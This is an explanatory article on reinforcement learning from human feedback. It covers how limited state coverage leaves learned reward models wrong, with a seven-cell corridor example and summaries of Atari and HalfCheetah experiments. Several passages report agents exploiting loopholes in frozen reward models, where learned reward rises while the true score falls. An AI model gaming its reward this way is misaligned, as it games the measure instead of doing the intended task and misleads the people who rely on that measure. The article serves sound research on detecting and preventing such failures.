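# Exploration and state diversity when policies are trained on learned reward models

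## How a policy trained on a learned reward gets stuck

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it picks its next action, to make the total reward as large as possible. This requires someone to specify how the reward is calculated. That is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, where a rough formula often rewards behaviour that its author never wanted.

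Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with human judgement. People watch pairs of short recordings of the agent and pick the better one, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on that network's output. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on Atari games and simulated robots, with people judging less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. Developers of language models later adopted it. The true reward measures what people want, and the learned reward is the reward model's estimate of it. In simulated experiments, researchers know the true reward and hide it from the learner. In real applications, nobody has it.

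Judgements of the policy's recorded behaviour shape the reward model, which in turn shapes the policy. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that an RLHF agent, unlike the learner in ordinary supervised learning, influences which data exist as well as which of them people label. A policy that visits few kinds of state (the agent's situation at a given moment) can therefore leave the reward model without evidence about better ones, so the learned reward doesn't encourage the policy to visit them. Researchers discuss this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that matter for finding a good policy.

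### The training loop

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, divide the loop into four steps, which then repeat:

1. The current policy, random at the start, acts in the environment. Each recorded run is a rollout.
2. A judge compares pairs of segments, short stretches of the rollouts. In the 2017 experiments a segment lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over the average pair.
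3. The reward model's parameters change to fit the comparisons collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much learned reward as it can, and the new policy produces the next rollouts.

Many experiments replace the human judge with a short script that looks up the true reward and picks the segment with the higher total. This costs little and lets researchers check how far the final policy falls short.

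Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Write R(A) for the learned reward summed over all steps of segment A. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If the summed rewards are 3 and 1, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, because the probability depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned reward to an average of zero before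 training the policy on it.

Fitting means reducing the cross-entropy loss, which penalises the reward model for giving a low probability to what the judge in fact chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[ \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \right]$$

If the judge picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. The values are swapped if the judge picked B, and both are one half for a tie. With the prediction of 0.88, the loss is 0.13 if the judge agrees and 2.13 if not.

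The trouble starts with what this sum leaves out. Suppose the reward model is a plain table with one number r(s) for each state s, and let n_A(s) be the number of steps that segment A spends in s. The slope of the loss with respect to one entry of the table is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial r(s)} = \sum_{(A,B)} \left[ P(A \succ B) - \mu_A \right] \left[ n_A(s) - n_B(s) \right]$$

For a state that occurs in no segment, the second bracket is always zero. The loss therefore doesn't depend on that state's entry, and training leaves the entry at its initial value. (The bracket is also zero for a state that both segments visit equally often, so even some visited states contribute nothing.) In a neural network, states share parameters, so fitting other states also shifts the values of unvisited ones. The direction of the shift depends on the architecture and the starting weights, since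 nobody has judged the unvisited states. McKinney and colleagues describe the learned reward outside the data as "largely unconstrained by the data".

### A corridor with seven cells

The consequence appears even in an environment of seven cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 4 and at each step moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays. The true reward is 1 for each step spent in cell 1, 10 for each step in cell 7 and 0 elsewhere. A rollout has seven steps, including the start, and the best one is 4-5-6-7-7-7-7, with a total reward of 40.

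The first policy is random, and its first rollout happens to wander to the left: 4-3-4-3-2-1-1. Cut three segments out of it, 4-3-4, 3-2-1 and 2-1-1, with true totals of 0, 1 and 2. The judge compares all three pairs and prefers the higher total each time. Let the reward model be a table of seven zeros and take one gradient step of size 1 on the summed loss. The table changes to this:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
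|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Learned reward | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three segments now have learned totals of −5, 2 and 5, which is the right order. The loss has dropped from 2.08 to 0.05, so the reward model fits its training data very well.

Cells 2, 3 and 4 have the same true reward, but the learned reward rises steadily towards cell 1. Cell 2 occurs only in segments that reach cell 1, so the reward model gives it some of the credit. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated robots, where the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually came before high reward. They suspected that this explained why training on the learned reward sometimes slightly beat training on the true one. In the corridor, the same effect makes it easier for the policy to learn to go to the wrong end.

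Under the learned reward, walking left and staying in cell 1 earns −2 − 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while walking right earns −2 and then nothing. The trained policy therefore walks left, stays in cell 1, and collects a true reward of 4 per rollout out of a possible 40.

The second round does not help. The new rollout, 4-3-2-1-1-1-1, contains the segments 4-3-2, 3-2-1, 2-1-1 and 1-1-1. Their true totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their learned totals are −2, 2, 5 and 6. Both sets of totals rank the segments in the same order, so the judge confirms every prediction. The same happens in later rounds. Each new batch of comparisons agrees with the reward model, so the entries for cells 5 to 7 never change, and a test on held-out comparisons from the same policy would show perfect accuracy.

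How firmly the policy is stuck depends on learned rewards that no judgement has changed. The zeros in cells 5 to 7 are just starting values. A neural network that continued the downward trend might put them at −3, −4 and −5, which would make the learned total for walking right even lower. If a network's starting weights happened to put 3 in each of these cells, the learned total for walking right would be 16. The policy would then go there, the judge would see cell 7, and the loop would have corrected itself by luck.

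A single comparison of 5-6-7 with 1-1-1, whose true totals are 10 and 3, would also be enough. The reward model gave the judge's choice, 5-6-7, a probability of about 0.0025, so the loss on this pair is large. One more gradient step of the same size raises the learned rewards of cells 5 to 7 to about 1 and lowers that of cell 1 to about −1. The best rollout under the learned reward now turns right, which a thousand more comparisons from around cell 1 could not have achieved.

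The corridor is artificial, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar case. The paper starts with an imperfect proxy reward and corrects it using comparisons. In one of its test grids, a reference policy visits only three of the cells that contain tomatoes. The standard preference loss raised the predicted reward along that policy's route, later policies copied the route, and none of them tried the tomato cells on the right-hand side of the grid. The paper fixed this with a loss that changes predictions only where the reward model has ranked a pair wrongly, and mostly lowers them, so cells outside the data keep their optimistic starting values. This presumably helps only if those values are optimistic in the right places.

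The problem also occurs in larger environments. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) report in *PB²* that policies trained on the current reward model keep producing similar pairs for the judge and can stay in local optima, where no small change to the policy improves the learned reward even though a much better policy exists. They call this an empirical observation, not a proof that a single policy must fail. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, to reduce the chance that an untrained reward model would lead to an irreversibly bad policy.

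### Other reasons for a low true reward

A policy can do badly under the true reward for reasons that have little to do with the corridor, and the remedies differ.

In the corridor example, the agent never visited the good states, so they were never judged. More varied comparisons fix this only if they include those states. Moving the agent around cells 1 to 4 would produce many different segments but wouldn't help, because none of them would include the missing states.

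The reverse error is a reward that is far too high in a state that no segment contains. A policy that finds such a state will settle there, as McKinney and colleagues found when they trained new policies on a frozen reward model. While the loop is still running, this error tends to correct itself, because the policy goes to the overrated state and the judge sees its rollouts and marks them down. Optimism about unvisited states would have helped the agent in the corridor, so this kind of error can be useful during collection but harmful once the comparisons stop.

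Varied comparisons should help here too, since a judged state no longer takes its value from the starting weights. However, there is evidence that fresh comparisons are sometimes not enough. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes an experiment that ran the loop for 50 rounds. Each round added comparisons of ten rollouts from the latest policy, both with one another and with older data. The reward model's test error ended up very low, but the policy's true reward stayed poor. A reward model can predict the judge's choices from a feature that is only correlated with what the judge cares about. Breaking that correlation requires data in which the two don't occur together, and new rollouts from the same policy may not contain any.

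When an option appears only once or twice in a fixed dataset, chance can make it look better or worse than it is. The Bradley-Terry model treats judges as noisy, so if two options differ by 1 in true reward, the worse one still wins about 27% of the time. A poor option can therefore win its only comparison, or a good one lose it. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study how this affects methods such as direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They construct a choice among three options with rewards between 0 and 1, where more than half of the data covers the best option. Several of these methods still have at least about a one in ten chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy. In another construction, the initial policy is already the best one, and training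 on the comparisons makes it worse. The usual safeguard, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, prevents neither outcome. More comparisons of the neglected options would prevent both, because the errors come from chance and average out.

More comparisons do not help when the learned reward is correct but too flat to guide the policy. A reward model for the corridor might assign 10 to cell 7 and 0 to every other cell. It would rank any segment that reaches cell 7 above any that does not, and its only mistake would be to ignore the small prize in cell 1. But from cell 4, a step in either direction leaves the reward at 0, so the policy has to reach cell 7 by chance before the learned reward can guide it. A judge who gives credit for partial progress could help. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, an agent that acts at random seldom overtakes another car, and the standard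 algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used had difficulty learning from the game's own score. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better. The improvement came from how people judged and would not have required more varied clips.

When the true reward is available, as it is in simulations, these cases are fairly easy to tell apart. One can run a known good policy and score its rollouts with the reward model. If their learned reward is low and their true reward is high, the reward model undervalues the good states. If the trained policy's own rollouts have a high learned reward and a low true reward, the policy has found states that the reward model overvalues. If the reward model ranks the good policy's rollouts above the trained policy's, but the trained policy never moves towards them, the problem is in the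 search. Outside simulations there is no true reward to check against, and the corridor example shows that high accuracy on the collected comparisons does not distinguish these cases.

### Exploring for the policy and exploring for the reward model

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a tradeoff in ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that visits only a limited part of its environment knows too little to make good decisions, but spending time on unfamiliar parts means giving up reward it could have had. The survey credits Thrun (1992) with dividing exploration methods, all of which aim to find reward, into undirected exploration, where the agent takes some actions at random, and directed exploration, where it seeks out states that it has rarely visited or that are likely to be informative.

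In that setting, an agent that reaches cell 7 once by chance immediately receives a reward of 10 and has a reason to return. The standard formulation assumes that the agent receives a reward signal for every state and action it tries, which *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) criticises as unrealistic outside simulations. Because there is no reward model to train, the agent does not also need to explore to collect data for one.

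With a learned reward, the same accidental visit to cell 7, the best cell in the corridor, gives a reward of 0, so the policy has no reason to go back. That can change only after the judge compares a segment containing cell 7 with another segment and the reward model fits the judge's answer. Exploration therefore has a second purpose, to find comparisons that would change the learned reward.

Exploring to improve the policy can conflict with exploring to improve the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues call this a "novel exploration-exploitation dilemma" because the agent can visit states that currently look good, or states that may well be bad but would improve the reward model. A clumsy rollout does little for the policy, but comparing it with another rollout may teach the reward model a lot. Most systems don't make this choice deliberately. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through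 Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses the term "passive exploration" for the common practice with language models, where people compare responses sampled directly from the current policy and the policy's randomness is the only source of variety.

Choosing comparison pairs carefully does not replace exploration. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This makes better use of existing rollouts, though on some tasks it did worse than random selection. It would not help in the corridor, because no selection rule can pick a segment that no rollout contains. Training has to send the agent to states it has not visited, and Kaufmann and colleagues knew of few works that try to do this.

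Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to where the agent should go. A reward model may be uncertain about many states that no good policy would ever enter, and judgements about those states are wasted. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps a set of candidate policies that could each still be the best, given the evidence so far, and selects the queries whose answers best separate their total rewards. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim their comparisons at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. By that standard, the comparison worth making in the corridor is between the left end and the right end.

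Another option is to explore before collecting any human judgments. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) first has the agent explore with no reward except an exploration bonus, and only then has it query the human teacher about the region it has covered. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose pairs of policies in advance, each time picking the pair whose behaviour differs most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. In the corridor, such a rule would soon pick a policy that walks right, whatever the first rollout looked like. People then judge all the pairs in one batch, and the policy trains on the result.

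Zhan and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the final policy comes within any chosen distance of the best one, with high probability. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption for a task like scrambling an egg. The number of comparisons it requires also grows exponentially with the largest total reward a rollout can have. This is because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better segment a 99.75% chance of winning when the reward gap is 6 and a 99.995% chance when it is 10, so a judge would have to compare similar pairs hundreds of times before the two gaps looked any different.

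## Atari games learned from human comparisons

Well before 2017, people were training agents by judging their actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier systems such as TAMER, in which a person repeatedly scored an agent's actions, but treats the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the field's primary reference. That paper covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games to keep the true reward hidden.

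On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games needed more. With 3,300 comparisons judged by a script, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, and in most games their agents did about as well as the script's or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the weaker results came from labelling errors, disagreements between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace, which may have concentrated the comparisons in narrow parts of the state space.

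### Comparisons from early training only

The first 500 Atari comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell to about half after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. Christiano and colleagues describe this schedule as a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the agent reaches new states. They also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones carried enough weight.

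In an ablation (an experiment that removes one component of a method), the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. The paper's explanation is that the states an agent visits change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

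The paper doesn't break down the early clips, but a random Pong player misses most balls and seldom scores, so comparisons of its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. Returning the ball forever is a good policy under a reward model trained on such comparisons, just as staying in cell 1 was in the corridor. The problem went away when comparisons continued throughout training, presumably because an agent that keeps a rally going sometimes scores by accident, without any special exploration, and the judge then sees it score.

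The ablation does not isolate the effect of coverage. Stopping the comparisons early means the reward model is not trained on clips of new good states, but it also means the judge cannot mark down states that the reward model overrates. The failure in Pong seems to come from the missing clips. The paper mentions other "bizarre behavior" without enough detail to tell which problem caused it.

For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Users normally rely on this limit to preserve enough exploration, but they warn that it may not be enough when the reward function keeps changing. A policy that has settled on one behaviour rarely tries anything else, so it may not discover that a revised reward model now gives a higher reward for something different. Christiano and colleagues therefore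 adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. They set it to 0.01 on every robot task except one, where they used 0.001. This was the only setting they changed from its usual value. They report no run without the change, so the paper does not show how much it helped.

### Games that random play cannot open up

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) argued in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that random exploration guided by preferences covers the state space poorly. If the agent's clips all look alike, the person comparing them can't convey much. The researchers added three games known for difficult exploration (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) to six of the seven games used in 2017.

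Montezuma's Revenge shows how little a judge can convey. The player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any points. An agent that plays at random almost never gets there, so nearly every clip from it has a true reward of zero, and a scripted judge calls nearly every pair a tie. With a tie, μ is one half for both segments, and the slope of the loss from the corridor example becomes

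$$\left[ P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right] \left[ n_A(s) - n_B(s) \right]$$

This pushes the learned totals of the two clips towards each other. Once they are equal, P is also one half, the slope is zero and the comparison has no further effect. A thousand ties would train the reward model to score everything so far as equally worthless, which is accurate but doesn't help the agent find the key. Ibarz and colleagues found a high proportion of ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

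To remedy this, they had an expert game tester play first and record three to nine episodes of each game. For Montezuma's Revenge, this came to 17,949 steps, or about 20 minutes of play at 15 steps per second. The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 an hour.

The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations, and the clips for the first 500 comparisons came from this imitating policy instead of a random one. The demonstrations also stayed in the agent's memory for the whole run, and an extra loss term kept the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of the alternatives. In some runs, the program also paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically recorded the demonstration as the better one. This added 1,000 comparisons.

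The table below compares scores after 50 million steps with a scripted judge and 6,800 comparisons. The third column uses demonstrations and automatic comparisons. The last column gives scores for the same learning algorithm, with demonstrations, trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues did not tabulate scores without demonstrations for the three added games, so their findings appear in words instead.

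| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | With demonstrations | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 | 106,000 |
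| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

The three exploration games and Q\*bert benefited greatly from demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half worked about as well as the full set. In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance, because the agents could already play better than the expert.

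These results fit the coverage argument, but the paper reports scores and doesn't measure which states the agents visited. The agents also did little random exploration, taking a random action 10% of the time at first and only 1% by step 100,000 of 50 million. They made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge without an expert, but might have done better with more exploration.

The learning algorithm can matter as much as the demonstrations. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the algorithm from the 2017 paper scored about 13,000 in Q\*bert with 5,500 comparisons and no demonstrations, close to the 14,000 their own agent reached with demonstrations. In Enduro the new algorithm did better, scoring 1,600 without expert help, while the 2017 algorithm scored 0 with a scripted judge. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that demonstrations were not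 the only way to raise the Q\*bert score.

### A better start or better comparisons

When training includes demonstrations, the policy starts out better, the judge has better clips to compare, and the policy keeps imitating the expert until the end. Runs without demonstrations lack all three advantages, so the improvement in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't show which of them mattered.

Runs with and without the automatic comparisons come closest to isolating the effect on the reward model, because they used the same demonstrations, initial imitation and imitation loss, and differed only in the reward model's training data. Adding the comparisons raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the games where exploration is hardest, and made no significant difference in most other games. Better comparisons therefore helped separately from imitation in those three games.

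Private Eye is the clearest case. An agent trained with ordinary comparisons did much worse than one that only imitated the expert, even though both had the same demonstrations. Training on a poor learned reward undid the benefit of starting from a good policy. With the automatic comparisons, the agent scored 52,000, more than the same algorithm scored when trained on the true reward. The automatic comparisons probably helped because each had a winner, while most ordinary pairs were ties.

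Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the imitation loss during training. This helped in Enduro, where imitating the expert was limiting the agent's performance, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye dropped as the loss faded. In those two games, the agent still needed the demonstrations after millions of steps of its own experience, apparently because the learned reward was not enough to keep it on the expert's route.

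Some of the remaining shortfall has nothing to do with the reward model. In Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm scored only 4,640 even with demonstrations and the true reward, while the expert scored 33,220. A perfect reward model would presumably have left most of that gap. The paper doesn't include a run in which demonstrations supply clips for the judge but the policy learns from scratch. Such a run would show how much the policy gains from better comparisons alone.

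### What demonstrations teach about bad states

A skilled player's recording contains few serious mistakes, so in the automatic comparisons, the evidence about bad states came from the early imitating policy's errors. These comparisons teach the reward model that the expert's clips are better than the policy's, but not which mistake made the difference or how bad it was. The comparisons can also be wrong, and in Breakout they lowered the agent's score. Good Breakout players tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it, which the tester never did.

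Ibarz and colleagues also asked the judge to compare pairs of demonstration clips so that the comparisons would cover more of the state space, but this did not change performance. They don't explain why, but two clips of competent play offer little contrast, and in a game with rare rewards many such pairs would be ties, so the reward model may learn little from the extra good states.

The demonstrations also didn't prevent bad behaviour that nobody had shown. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished, frozen reward models, the agents in all three exploration games found loopholes that raised the learned reward while the game score fell. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) similarly notes that in safety tasks, demonstrations alone don't locate the boundary between permissible and impermissible actions. One response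 is to generate bad examples. D-REX, a method described in *SPLASH!* (2025), adds noise to a demonstrator's policy to produce a ranked set of runs, then learns a reward from the ranking. However, the underlying method for learning from rankings had trouble with Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, so ranked examples don't remove the difficulty of long games.

In Seaquest, the expert averaged 74,374 points, but the agent with demonstrations scored about 500 and never learned to bring its submarine up for air. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty for the end of a game, which was too small to outweigh the extra time the agent gained for shooting enemies. They also say the comparisons didn't convey how much more valuable it was to collect divers and bring them to the surface. A judge gives the same answer when comparing rewards of 100 and 10 as when comparing 11 and 10, so the reward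 model can learn that the first gap is larger only from other pairs with rewards in between.

Human annotators tried to supply some of the missing information themselves, with mixed results. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. Rewarding partial progress had worked in 2017 in Enduro, where any progress towards passing a car was useful, but in Montezuma's Revenge a step in a promising direction may lead nowhere. Annotators also made errors in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which hardly mattered in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

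### Later work on demonstrations and exploration

More recent work shows that demonstrations can reduce exploration. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) first train a policy to imitate an expert. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, then limits the search to policies that behave similarly enough to this one, and selects the most uncertain pairs for a judge to compare. It therefore still explores, but within a set of policies that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

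They measure success by regret, the total amount by which the chosen policies fall short of the best one over T rounds. With n demonstrations, their bound is

$$R_T \leq \tilde{O}\left( \sqrt{T}\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}} \right)$$

Õ omits constants and slowly growing factors, and γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state-action pair. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves the second term. If the expert rarely visits some state, γ_min is small and the guarantee requires many more demonstrations.

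In two small discrete environments and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or preference learning alone. It also ruled out candidate policies faster than the preference-only learner, which explored more broadly. Faster elimination is an advantage if the demonstrations come from the best policy, as the proof assumes. An expert like the Enduro player would violate this assumption, and Macuglia and colleagues note that too tight a boundary can exclude the best policy.

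Imitation can also lose actions that the expert would have taken. Suppose an expert chooses a certain action 10% of the time in some state, and the demonstrations visit that state five times. The chance that the action never appears is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a policy that copies the observed frequencies will then never try it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) constructs environments where, with too few demonstrations, the copied policy lacks a necessary action half the time, and no number of further rollouts from it is enough to learn a near-optimal policy.

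Their solution is to train the policy on the range of expert behaviours consistent with the demonstrations. The policy copies the demonstrations closely where there are many examples and spreads its choices more widely where there are few. On simulated and real robot tasks, this made later reinforcement learning more effective without making the starting policy worse. Those experiments used known rewards, so they don't show whether the method improves a reward model. But in the protocol of Ibarz and colleagues, the imitating policy also supplies the first clips that the judge compares, so any action it never takes would be missing from those comparisons.

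*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns of a similar loss later in training, when a policy that explores too little may never use information found only in the demonstrations. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines comparisons with demonstrations. It weights the steps of each compared recording by their similarity to expert demonstrations, and improves success rates on robot manipulation with a few hundred comparisons. It does not bear on the exploration problem, because its agent never interacts with the environment during training and the recordings already fix which states the reward model can learn about.

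## Retraining new policies on a frozen reward model

A policy can score well at the end of training even if its reward model is flawed, because the judge corrects the reward model's errors throughout. A stricter test is to stop collecting comparisons, freeze the reward model's parameters, and train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The new policy's true reward then shows whether a policy can learn the task from the reward model without further comparisons. McKinney and colleagues call the original policy the sampler, because its rollouts supply the segments that the judge compares.

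Ibarz and colleagues ran a short version of this test on their nine Atari games, using the reward model from the most successful run of each game. Although the new agents had a finished reward model from the first step, they did not score significantly higher in any game than the agents trained alongside it. They scored much lower in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found the loopholes described earlier.

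Ibarz and colleagues had also plotted the reward from these models against the game score for successfully trained agents. With a scripted judge, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But the plots covered only the behavior of successful agents, and a new agent does many other things early in training.

During ordinary training, the learned reward also sometimes rose for a while as the score fell, but Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. New comparisons close only the loopholes the current agent has found, so a finished reward model may still contain others.

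None of this matters to someone who only needs the sampler and can discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method used this way learns a policy and not really a reward function. They add that a reusable reward model is useful in practice because people may later want to train a policy with a better algorithm or a different network.

### Better samplers and worse retrained policies

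McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A scripted judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments. It sampled its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the worse segment.

McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's training budget, the total number of steps it takes in the environment while the reward model is being learned, from 1 million to 8 million. They kept the number of comparisons at about 40 in each of 50 rounds, so the sampler trained for about 20,000 steps between rounds with the smallest budget and 160,000 with the largest. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50. The new policies used the same algorithm and settings as the sampler.

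Larger budgets produced better samplers but worse retrained policies. A researcher who evaluated only the sampler would choose the 8-million-step budget, which produced the reward model that was worst at training a new policy.

To find out why, McKinney and colleagues looked at example sets of comparisons from both ends of the range. With 8 million steps, the segments were concentrated in high-reward behaviour, because the sampler soon ran well and seldom did anything else. With 1 million steps, they were spread more evenly from poor to good. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running when its training data contains little else, and then gives poor guidance to a new policy that cannot run yet. They also point to the shortage of segments with intermediate reward.

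The Bradley-Terry formula shows why that shortage could matter. If every comparison pairs two fast segments or two slow ones, adding 0.1 to the learned reward of every slow state changes no predicted probability, because both segments in each slow pair gain 5 over their 50 steps. These comparisons cannot determine whether slow running is worth more or less than fast running. Determining that requires pairs that mix the two, or segments in which the robot speeds up.

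This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment varied the sampler's budget and the mix of segments changed along with it. A direct test would be to replace some of the comparisons from an 8-million-step run with comparisons of slow and clumsy running, and see whether the retrained policies improve.

### Starting where the sampler no longer goes

The corridor from the first section shows how a good sampler can leave behind a poor reward model. This time, let the first rollout happen to go the right way, 4-5-6-7-7-7-7. The judge compares all pairs of its segments 4-5-6, 5-6-7, 6-7-7 and 7-7-7, whose true totals are 0, 10, 20 and 30. One gradient step of size 1 from a table of zeros gives these values:

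| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 5 |

The route to cell 7 has a total reward of −1.5 − 2 − 1.5 + 4 × 5 = 15, the highest possible. A sampler that already follows this route cannot increase its reward by changing. But a new policy begins with random moves. A step to the left gives a reward of 0, while the first two steps to the right give −2 and −1.5, so the policy may learn to stay in cell 3 before it reaches cell 7, where the reward is 5. The learned reward has the right optimum but makes it hard for a new policy to find.

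A different starting value can also change the optimal policy. If cell 3 had started at 3 instead of 0, waiting there would earn −1.5 + 6 × 3 = 16.5, and even a perfect learner would turn left. The sampler might never expose this error, because it no longer visits cell 3 and the judge therefore gets no segments from there.

This failure differs from the earlier one, in which the sampler stuck in cell 1 did badly because no one had judged the better states it had yet to reach. Here the sampler does well, but there are too few comparisons of the poor and middling states it left long ago. Judging some clumsy behaviour throughout training would supply those comparisons, while more exploration beyond the sampler's current behaviour might not.

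Avoiding the two failures also requires comparisons from different stages of training. Training the reward model on only the latest comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did, suits a sampler whose behaviour keeps changing, but it discards the early comparisons that a new policy would probably need first.

### False rewards in a rarely visited room

McKinney and colleagues studied overrated states more closely in a 20-by-20 grid. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the grid into an outside room and an inside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The scripted judge made 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments while the sampler trained for 500,000 steps, and a tenth of the comparisons came from random rollouts at the start. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

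Because this environment was small, they could calculate the near-optimal policy for the frozen reward directly, allowing for a little randomness in its actions, instead of training it by trial and error. If the retrained policy was poor, the fault therefore had to lie in the learned reward rather than in a failed search.

With a single reward model, some retrained policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With a reward ensemble of five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so evaluating only the samplers would have missed the ensemble's benefit.

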